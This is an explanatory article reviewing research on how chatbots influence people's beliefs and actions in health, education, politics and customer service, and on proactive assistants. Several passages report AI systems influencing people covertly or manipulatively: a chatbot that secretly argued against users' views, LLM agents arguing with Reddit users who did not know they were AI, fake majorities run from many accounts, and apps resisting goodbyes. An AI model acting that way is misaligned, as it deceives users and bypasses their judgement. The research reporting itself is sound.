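# Social influence of chatbots: what they change in health, education and customer service

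## What counts as social influence by a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. One of the earliest, ELIZA, dates from 1966. Until about 2023, most chatbots were rule-based, meaning they followed scripts and decision trees written in advance. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and composes each reply afresh. Researchers who study the social influence of chatbots examine how conversations with them change what people think, feel or do.

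To show that a chatbot influenced someone, a researcher needs a change in the person and a good reason to think that the conversation produced it. A conversation can go smoothly and please the user without changing anything. An exercise coach on someone's phone may suggest a longer walk tomorrow, but people often install an exercise app because they have already decided to exercise. A student may solve a fractions problem with a tutoring chatbot's hints and fail the next one without them. The assistant on a shop's website may recommend a jacket that the customer had already picked before the chat began.

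### Systems built to influence

*Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier social science in defining social influence as a change in a person's thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour that results from interaction with another party. This includes a better mood as well as a purchase, whether or not anyone intended the change.

Within this broad field they mark off a narrower class of systems, those meant to influence their users. Developers had long sorted conversational programs into two types. Task-oriented systems help users with a task they already want done, such as booking a flight. Open-domain systems chat about anything and mainly keep the user company. An exercise-coaching chatbot fits neither type. It has a task, but the user may not want to exercise that day. It also makes small talk and offers sympathy, but it does so to get the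 user walking.

The goal of an influence system can differ from the user's, and even conflict with it. A program that haggles for a seller does better the more the buyer overpays. The line between influence systems and other chatbots is not sharp, and Chawla and colleagues do not claim that it is. A booking program arguably becomes an influence system once the airline sets it to sell seat upgrades.

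They propose three axes for judging such a system. Linguistic performance is how fluent, consistent and coherent its language is. Influence outcome is the change the developers wanted, measured objectively, for example by the agreed price or the weight a patient loses after therapy. Partner perception is the user's opinion of the system, including satisfaction, liking and willingness to talk to it again. They ask researchers to consider all three together, because a buyer who gets a low price but angers the seller has arguably failed.

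A chatbot can do well on one axis and badly on another. Bickmore and Picard found this years before LLMs with an animated exercise coach called Laura, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*. They randomly assigned 101 adults to three groups for a month. Everyone got a pedometer, charts of their own progress and reading material about walking. The first group got nothing else. The second also had a daily scripted conversation with Laura about goals and obstacles. The third had these conversations with a more sociable Laura, which joked, sympathised and referred back to earlier talks.

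After 30 days, users of the sociable version liked Laura more (5.21 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale). At the last session 69% of them chose a sentimental goodbye over a plain "Bye", against 35% of those with the plain version, a gap of 34 percentage points. Among participants who credited anyone with getting them to exercise, more named Laura than named friends, family or a workout partner. Yet the sociable Laura's users exercised no more than the plain Laura's users, and across the whole sample the groups with Laura did not significantly outdo the group without. (Among the least active participants they did, but the researchers defined that subgroup only after the study had begun.)

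Liking a chatbot is an opinion of it, and whether someone goes for a walk depends on many other things too. Bickmore and Picard cite a theory of persuasion in which a likeable source persuades people mainly on matters that are of little importance to them.

### The ladder of outcomes

Influence outcome needs finer divisions, because studies stop measuring at very different points. Five rungs lead from what people believe to what lasts.

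| Rung | Exercise coach | Tutor | Shop assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The user agrees that walking is good for the heart | The student thinks fractions are worth learning | The customer believes the dearer jacket is better |
| Intention | Plans to walk tomorrow | Plans to revise on Sunday | Says they would buy it |
| Self-reported action | Writes "30 minutes" in a diary | Reports two hours of study | Tells a survey that they bought it |
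| Observed action | A phone records the steps | Software logs the exercises completed | The shop records the sale |
| Lasting result | Still walks months later | Passes a test without the tutor | Keeps the jacket |

Belief and intention are attitude outcomes, which record what people say they think, support or mean to do, while behavioural outcomes concern what they do. Self-report ranks below observation because people forget, round up and like to please. Some measures combine the two. The pedometers in the Laura trial were meant to provide an objective count, but participants read off the numbers and reported them. The trial also reached the top rung, though only briefly. Two weeks after the conversations stopped, 63% of those who completed the study were no more active than at the start.

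Ratings of the chatbot, or of how convincing a message seems, do not count as social influence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined seven studies, warns that perceived effectiveness may overstate real persuasion. It used measures of intention or compliance instead wherever a study offered them.

A chatbot's effect on beliefs is weak evidence of its effect on intentions, and the same is true of intentions and behaviour. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes the effects of conversational AI on these three outcomes as not interchangeable, and in the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), attitude change and behaviour change did not correlate. Studies can address this by measuring several outcomes in the same people, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did at Google DeepMind with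 10,101 participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, talked to an LLM or read information cards, and rated the belief again. Participants then chose whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to commit money.

### Separating the chatbot's effect from everything else

People who use an exercise chatbot tend to want to exercise already, so comparing them with non-users gives only weak evidence that the chatbot influenced them. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random to the chatbot or to a comparison group. The groups then start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the chatbot if it is too large to be explained by chance.

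The comparison group matters as much as the randomisation. Users of the sociable Laura went from about 8,800 steps a day in the first week to 10,100 in the third, but the people without Laura had a slightly larger rise, from about 8,200 to 9,700. The pedometers and charts, or simply the knowledge of being in a study, could explain both rises. Without the comparison group, researchers might have attributed the 1,300 extra steps a day to Laura.

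The people without Laura still received something, so they formed an active control. Comparing a chatbot with an active control is a harder test than comparing it with nothing or a waiting list, because it isolates what the conversation adds. Akbulut and colleagues made their test harder still by giving the control group cards to read that also favoured one option, so one-sided information alone could not explain an advantage for the LLM.

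Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare them by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. The gap in liking for the two Lauras was 5.21 − 4.61 = 0.60 points. The SD in both groups was about 1.33, so the effect was 0.60 / 1.33, or roughly 0.45 SD. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is close to medium. The same calculation for steps in the last nine days of the trial gives about −0.27 SD, because the sociable Laura's users walked some 900 fewer steps a day than the plain Laura's. With around thirty people in each group, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, so we can't tell from this trial whether sociability made people walk more or less.

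### Persuasion, manipulation and influence that nobody planned

A trial can show that a chatbot changed people without showing whether it did so fairly. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, is deliberate influence through reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, a shop's chatbot persuades when it points out that only one of two jackets has sealed seams, which the customer can check, but manipulates when it invents a shortage to rush the customer.

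Researchers distinguish persuasion from manipulation in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and reserve "rational persuasion" for the honest kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping and stresses that manipulation often works covertly. The underlying test is much the same in both, namely whether the influence engages or bypasses the person's judgement. Emotional appeals are hard to classify because they can distract from the merits of an argument but can also give someone a true and relevant reason, as when a coaching chatbot reminds a father that he wanted to keep up with his children.

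Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged. They count deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. They then describe two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that harms them. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

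Persuasion and manipulation both require someone to intend an effect. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) makes intent part of the definition of persuasion, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. On Fogg's view, machines have no intentions of their own, so a computer's intent comes from its designer, from someone who gives it to another person, or from a user who adopts it to change their own attitudes or behaviour. The source of the intent bears directly on the conflict of goals, since a coaching chatbot handed out by an employer may serve different goals from the same chatbot installed by a user who wants to get fit.

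LLMs are hard to place in this scheme, because they produce persuasive language that nobody asked for. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations between five LLMs and users who wanted information or advice, starting from questions posted on Reddit. Without any instruction to persuade, the models used at least one recognised persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human answers to the same posts. Appeals to logic dominated the models' replies, except in conversations about mental health, where 53.1% of replies contained encouragement.

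The near-perfect score is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is wide enough to include giving a logical argument or cheering someone up, which is often what a person seeking advice wants. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five audited models, also did most of the labelling, and the audit involved no real users who could be influenced. Still, the audit makes it hard to argue that influence happens only when a developer plans it.

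### Why people respond socially to software

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that knowing a program is a program does little to reduce its social influence on users. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply the social rules they use with other people to machines that give off social cues. The proposed explanation is that people evolved to respond this way because, for most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially.

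In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people apply the rule that they should help those who help them to computers. They gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In one, a computer appeared to search the web for the participant and returned either very useful or mediocre information. In the other, participants could make as many colour comparisons on a computer's screen as they liked, supposedly to help it build a palette suited to human eyes. Half the participants compared colours on the computer from the search task and half on an identical one.

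After good help, people completed an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for a different one. They also worked longer and made fewer mistakes for the computer that had helped them. After poor help, people made more mistakes for the computer that had given it than for one they hadn't used before. The experiment measured what people did, assigned them to groups at random and included a control group. Many later chatbot studies lack at least one of these features, but each of the four groups here had only 19 people.

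Another founding experiment failed to replicate. In 1994 Nass and colleagues had participants take a lesson from a computer that praised its own teaching, and then rate it. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer rated it higher than those who used an identical one in the next room (5.6 against 4.5), as if to be polite. Each group had only 10 people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

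Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty and fades as people get used to a technology. Alternatively, participants today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both machines. The original result may also have been a fluke caused by a tiny sample.

How far people respond socially to chatbots is still an open question. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* suggests that they may do so because the technology is still new and transmits far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. This is only an expectation. In the experiments in *One size fits all?*, people did not show robots the consideration they show other humans. The safest assumption is that people respond socially to some software some of the time, and that the strength of the response needs measuring for each system.

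A chatbot can have a strong effect that isn't social. Fogg, who proposed studying computers as persuasive technology, gave them three roles. As a tool, a computer makes an action easier or supplies information, as a heart-rate monitor does when it sounds an alarm. As a medium, it lets people experience consequences; Fogg's example is a museum exhibit that simulated the risk of HIV infection from hypothetical choices. As a social actor, it encourages and praises, like the CD-ROM character who urged children to eat vegetables. A chatbot usually fills more than one role. If the shop assistant raises sales, the cause may be its manner, or it may just find the right size faster than the search box does.

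### Two social characteristics

Designers can vary how socially a chatbot behaves. *How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2020) draws 11 social characteristics from 56 studies of text-based chatbots. It groups them into conversational intelligence (managing the exchange), social intelligence (habits such as manners) and personification (the identity and personality the chatbot presents). Two of the 11 come up repeatedly in health, education and customer service.

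Proactivity is part of conversational intelligence. A proactive chatbot starts a conversation, raises a new topic or offers help unasked. (In medicine, "proactive care" means preventive care.) Chaves and Gerosa found proactivity in 18 studies. It helped some chatbots keep students thinking or patients engaged, but it irritated people when the timing was wrong. Users of one workplace chatbot objected to being asked about their unfinished tasks twice a day.

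Emotional intelligence falls under social intelligence and appeared in 14 studies. For a chatbot, it means detecting a user's feelings and adapting its replies to them, and it does not imply that the chatbot feels anything. Several of these studies reported warmer relations and longer conversations, which mostly concern partner perception. It is hard to find the right level of emotional intelligence. Users in one study, for example, thought a chatbot designed as an "emotional buddy" cared too much.

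## How persuasive are chatbots, and do people act on it?

When people agree to a text conversation, current chatbots change their minds more than skilled human persuaders do. Chatbots can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums. Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in ordinary life, where people can ignore a chatbot or never bring up the subject it is set to argue about.

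### Chatbots against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared LLMs with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an LLM or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an LLM about a non-political topic.

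The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For each group of human persuaders, the table gives their effect compared with the control group and the LLMs' lead over them, in points on the 0–100 scale.

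| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | The LLMs' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

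The LLMs moved opinion by about 13 points and the debaters by about eight. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an LLM, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the LLMs' average.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the LLM that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the LLM would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but became only about one point more persuasive, which could be chance. Limiting the length and speed of the LLM's replies made far more difference. Without limits, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the LLMs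 to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the LLMs and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The experiment gives no evidence that LLMs argue better than experts per word, but they cover much more material in the same conversation. That is still an advantage in ordinary use, where nobody slows a chatbot down.

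Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers had 2,782 participants rate the proposals again. The LLMs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two studies used different models and topics, but together they suggest that over a third of the effect remains after a month and perhaps a seventh after five to ten months. The remaining effect also suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for months.

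The format probably favoured the chatbots, because all the conversations were in writing and between strangers, while canvassers mostly work by talking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of these experts.

### From opinions to actions

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to the LLM (Claude Opus 4.6) raised it by 21.3p. The LLM persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who gave. About four and a half months later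 the researchers offered a new £1 bonus, and neither effect was still detectable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether an LLM could get people to sign real political petitions. The study involved 14,779 UK adults and eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An LLM spent about seven minutes urging each person in the treatment group to sign, while the control group talked to an LLM about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press the button. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

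These experiments also found no reliable link between how much a version of the conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing. The first experiment tested 15 versions, made by combining five LLMs with three kinds of conversation. Across them, the correlation (r) between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two rise in perfect step. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

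The correlations are across versions of the conversation, not across people, so they do not show that someone who changes their mind is no more likely to sign. They are also imprecise. With only 15 versions, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 would fit the result, and with eight strategies the range is roughly −0.6 to 0.8. In the second experiment there was also little variation in signing to explain, because every strategy raised it by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The figures still give reason to doubt that the conversation that best changes opinions will also best change behaviour.

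The results on information are stronger evidence of a gap between changing opinions and getting people to act. In the first experiment, LLMs told to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for LLMs given other instructions, yet signing rose by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but came last for signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, so fact-filled conversations did move people to act, but no more than other kinds of appeal did. Across the 15 versions, how much participants felt they had learned closely tracked the effects on opinion (r = 0.87) but not the effects on signing (r = −0.15).

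One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who opposes nuclear disarmament may learn enough in seven minutes to become unsure, but unsure people rarely sign petitions. A long-standing supporter has less to learn and may only need to be asked. Political scientists call the first process persuasion and the second mobilisation. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but the ranking of the strategies is consistent with it. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the LLM mix all the approaches raised it most, by 23.7 points.

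The LLM in the donation experiment was also instructed to supply facts, but those facts were about what a donation achieves, which gives a person who already likes the charity a reason to act now. A chatbot that only gives advice may not have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither an LLM's advice nor a person's changed how people split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity.

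### Why chatbots persuade

Coached debaters and slowed-down LLMs were equally persuasive, which suggests that persuasiveness depends on the amount of information given. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found about 37 from an unrestricted LLM and about 12 from a slowed one. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with LLMs, the average number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasive effect between humans and LLMs.

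It is unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to matter less than many feared. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that tailoring added little to persuasion in the *Levers* study, which had more than 42,000 participants.

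A newer experiment, *Just the Facts* (2026), is only weak evidence against the importance of volume. An LLM tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under various restrictions. Forbidding it to use evidence and reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Asking it to be brief did not, although that cut the text from 1,226 words to 588 per conversation and the number of claims from 26 to 18. This cut was too small to be a good test. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and it fell by 4.2 points when LLMs made 12 claims instead of 37. At that rate, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which the conspiracy experiment could easily have missed because its margin of error was about four points. Both sets of results indicate that a chatbot needs facts to change opinions,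 but not how many it needs.

A second explanation is that people resist an argument less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with an LLM that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. An LLM wrote the replies in both cases, so what participants were told must have made the difference.

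According to Tomaino, people enjoy changing someone's mind, but they see little point in arguing with a machine whose position they think is fixed. Arguing also makes people think of new reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. If this is right, the machine's advantage should shrink when people have a reason to argue with it. It shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. Few people feel strongly about morning exercise, so it is unclear whether they would be as passive when a chatbot attacks their party or religion.

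This could explain why the LLMs beat the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not label the persuaders, but a 294-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong hint that it came from an LLM. Slowing the LLMs down removed that hint along with the extra facts, and participants rated the slowed LLMs as more humanlike. The slowed LLMs may therefore have lost some of their advantage because people argued back more. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of claims also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best, and their listeners had no machine to defer to.

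People are somewhat harder to persuade when they distrust the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the LLM was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the warning pushed back more. Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained, which is a lot for a source that people had just been told was biased against their side.

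Several chatbots can influence a person by outnumbering them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the lengths of lines often went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research that used AI to simulate small group chats about politics, in which people often adjusted the opinions they stated towards the dominant view. One operator can exploit this tendency by running many accounts at little cost to fake a majority.

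This kind of pressure is different from persuasion by facts. A person may agree with the group just to avoid friction, without changing their mind, so an opinion stated in a group chat is weaker evidence of a changed mind than a private rating afterwards. Several agents also tend to produce more arguments than one, so to show that the majority itself has an effect, an experiment would have to hold the arguments constant and vary only how many agents make them.

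### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

In all the experiments on petitions, policies and donations, people were paid to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that captive attention. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

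Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to one percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Two explanations could account for this roughly tenfold difference. If covert argument works as well as open argument, only about one participant in eleven would have raised the policy (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09). If everyone raised it, covert argument would have to be about a tenth as effective, perhaps because it came in passing or its effect had faded by the end. How much each explanation contributes depends on how often the policy came up. Either way, a chatbot's effect in a conversation devoted to a subject is a poor guide to its effect in everyday use.

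Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, account for this when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. They use a model from political science in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. Chatbots do well at gaining acceptance. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, seven LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people, with Claude models the strongest and Grok the weakest. The need to reach people first makes this advantage more modest. Simon cites an estimate from the 2025 framework that persuading a voter costs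 $48–75 with chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes the sceptical case further and argues that AI persuasion is missing from the real world altogether. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages got replies from only 1.7% of them. If everyone who replied moved as much as participants did after the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the effect across everyone texted would be 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but it is much smaller than the laboratory figure. It is also an overestimate, because only 10–20% of those who replied kept the exchange going for an hour or more, and some of the rest presumably left before any real argument began.

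A low reply rate doesn't necessarily mean that persuasion failed. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were using these systems to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This says little about chatbots, because advertisements don't converse with voters and polls miss for many reasons. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models, none of which gained a real audience. That report is from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters existed, and could only cover operations that OpenAI had caught.

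People who take the risk more seriously accept that attention is scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But those concerned about the risk worry that chatbots have a growing number of opportunities to persuade. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and campaigns and covert operations have reportedly begun to hold two-way conversations by text. The effect of any one exchange fades, but nobody yet knows whether repeated exchanges would sustain or increase it.

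There is little direct evidence of how persuasive chatbots are in public debate, partly for ethical reasons. In one field experiment, researchers had LLM agents argue with Reddit users who did not know they were talking to AI, and stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the persuasive tactics in the agents' comments, but an analysis of tactics alone cannot show how many people changed their minds.

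For now the sceptics have the better evidence on political opinion. Of these studies, the eight-week experiment comes closest to testing everyday use with random assignment, and its effect was close to zero. It measured attitudes, so it is weaker evidence about people who already agree with a cause, whom a single request can move to act. The chatbot it tested also discussed the topic only when users raised it. One that raised the topic itself would reach more people but lose some goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and the UK saw outreach that aimed to persuade them as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. They were also somewhat less willing to take part in it, although the drop in the US was just short of statistical significance.

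## Does it matter if the chatbot speaks first?

A chatbot that speaks first has more chances to influence people than one that waits to be asked, but also more chances to annoy them. Experiments have measured the annoyance better than the benefit.

### What a proactive chatbot does

To speak first, a chatbot has to detect a reason to speak. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) gives the example of a phone assistant that can see a half-finished shopping list and a text message from the user's roommate, who is out of soap. Together, the list and the message suggest adding soap. Most cues are less clear. *ProAgent* (2025), which tested a proactive assistant with 20 people, concludes that a relevant object or setting is not enough to justify help. For example, someone who walks past a bakery may not want bread.

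The program then decides whether to interrupt, and developers can set the threshold for this high or low. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes an experiment with three settings in group chats between two people and an AI. One version talked constantly, even when it had little to add. Another spoke whenever it had something relevant to say, and the third stayed quiet unless its persona was strongly interested in the topic. Because good timing is hard to automate, researchers sometimes start with a person in the program's place. For *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a hidden researcher watched 14 people explore a data dashboard, listened to them think aloud and chose when to send a message.

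The next step is to choose the message. A rule-based chatbot picks a prewritten one, while an LLM can write one to suit the person's day. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), an LLM suggested that a participant who was busy with exams keep a log of short walks between study sessions.

Finally, the program records how the user responds, whether by replying, dismissing the message, ignoring it or going for a walk. It can use this to choose better next time, for instance with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option works best in each situation. It can also learn the wrong lesson, for example that a user who ignored one message never wants reminders. The 34 participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) valued assistants that learned steadily and that they could correct.

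Proactive chatbots differ in what triggers them. A scheduled reminder goes out at a set time, and some universities text students about deadlines this way. A behavioural prompt responds to what the user does or fails to do, such as taking no steps since lunch. An unasked suggestion comes up in a conversation the user started, as when a shop's chatbot mentions a matching scarf. People may react differently to each. A reminder at an agreed time repeats the user's own plan, whereas a prompt about inactivity also reveals that the program has been tracking the user's activity.

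Check-ins can be clumsy even when people have agreed to them. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Rho and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people an agent that regularly started conversations about their plans for the day. Over 14 days, the agent's problems included being rigid, taking its turn too early and promising more than it could do.

### Assistants that now message first

Widely used assistants have begun to speak first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented a feature that did research overnight and showed the user suggestions in the morning. The company argued that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what people know to ask for. OpenAI later retired Pulse and moved its daily briefings to scheduled tasks.

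According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free users can have up to three active scheduled tasks. Plus and Pro subscribers can also set up tasks that start after an event, such as an email arriving. In September 2026 OpenAI added "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. In late October it began a test for Pro subscribers in the United States in which dots can also text users unprompted with updates that may be relevant.

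Meta (2026) says its agent Muse, launched in September, "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas" in its own app or on WhatsApp. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive it is. According to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*, if users link their Ticketmaster or OpenTable accounts, Muse can message them about a concert or a restaurant table and book it with one click. An unprompted message can therefore lead directly to a purchase. *Google tests proactive AI guidance app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Google was testing a related app, Dreambeans, in June.

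These announcements provide little evidence of how much the messages influence users. OpenAI's launch post for Pulse quotes a student who found it helpful, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the help page on the feature's retirement, mentions "strong engagement" with tasks. Neither reports a measured effect on what users did afterward.

### Why speaking first could help or backfire

The simplest benefit of a chatbot speaking first is that it can remind people of things they already want to do. Someone may intend to take a walk and forget, and a prompt at the right moment can get them to go without changing any of their beliefs. Speaking first also reaches people who don't know what to ask for. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, calls this the "blank page" problem, where people who can ask an assistant for anything may feel overwhelmed and not ask at all. A suggestion can also save effort,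 because accepting a booking is easier than making one.

The most obvious drawback of a chatbot speaking first is that it can interrupt people. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) cites Liao and colleagues' field study of a workplace assistant, which found that interrupting users was risky, especially when they had busy schedules. People may also feel they are losing control. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that users prefer personalisation they have chosen, and that unexpected prompts may fragment their attention. Unrequested help can also feel like a judgement, since it may imply that the person isn't coping.

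These costs fall on everyone who receives a message, but only some of the recipients needed it. The balance therefore depends heavily on how well the chatbot chooses its occasions. A user who gets too many useless messages may turn them off, and the chatbot then loses the chance to send a useful one. (Some companion apps take the initiative at the other end of the conversation, by resisting a goodbye.)

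### Experiments on unasked help

Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, had 30 people order three-course meals by voice from an assistant called Food Genie. A hidden researcher selected its lines. Each participant ordered three times, and the assistant did not comment on the food in the first round. In one later round, it said right after a choice that the dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the participant wanted to reconsider. In the other, it waited until the participant had chosen all the dishes, asked whether they wanted feedback and, if they agreed, told them that a dish was high in salt.

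People listened to the menu again and reconsidered their choices more often with either kind of feedback than with none, and the two kinds did not differ reliably. The unasked remark made people pause about 0.7 seconds longer before answering than in the round without feedback. The extra pause was about 0.6 seconds for the remark they had agreed to hear, but that difference could be chance. It is less clear whether people ended up with different meals. Dubiel and colleagues report that people changed dishes more often with feedback than without, but also write that people's curiosity after the unasked remark did not lead them to change their selections.

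Participants found the assistant more persuasive when it gave feedback, but when it did so without asking first, they rated its behaviour 1.0 point less appropriate on an 11-point scale. When it asked first, the drop was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Eight people felt judged for their choices, and one recalled thinking, "Who are you to be telling me that?" In interviews, 11 participants preferred the version that asked first, nine saw no difference and nobody preferred the version that didn't ask.

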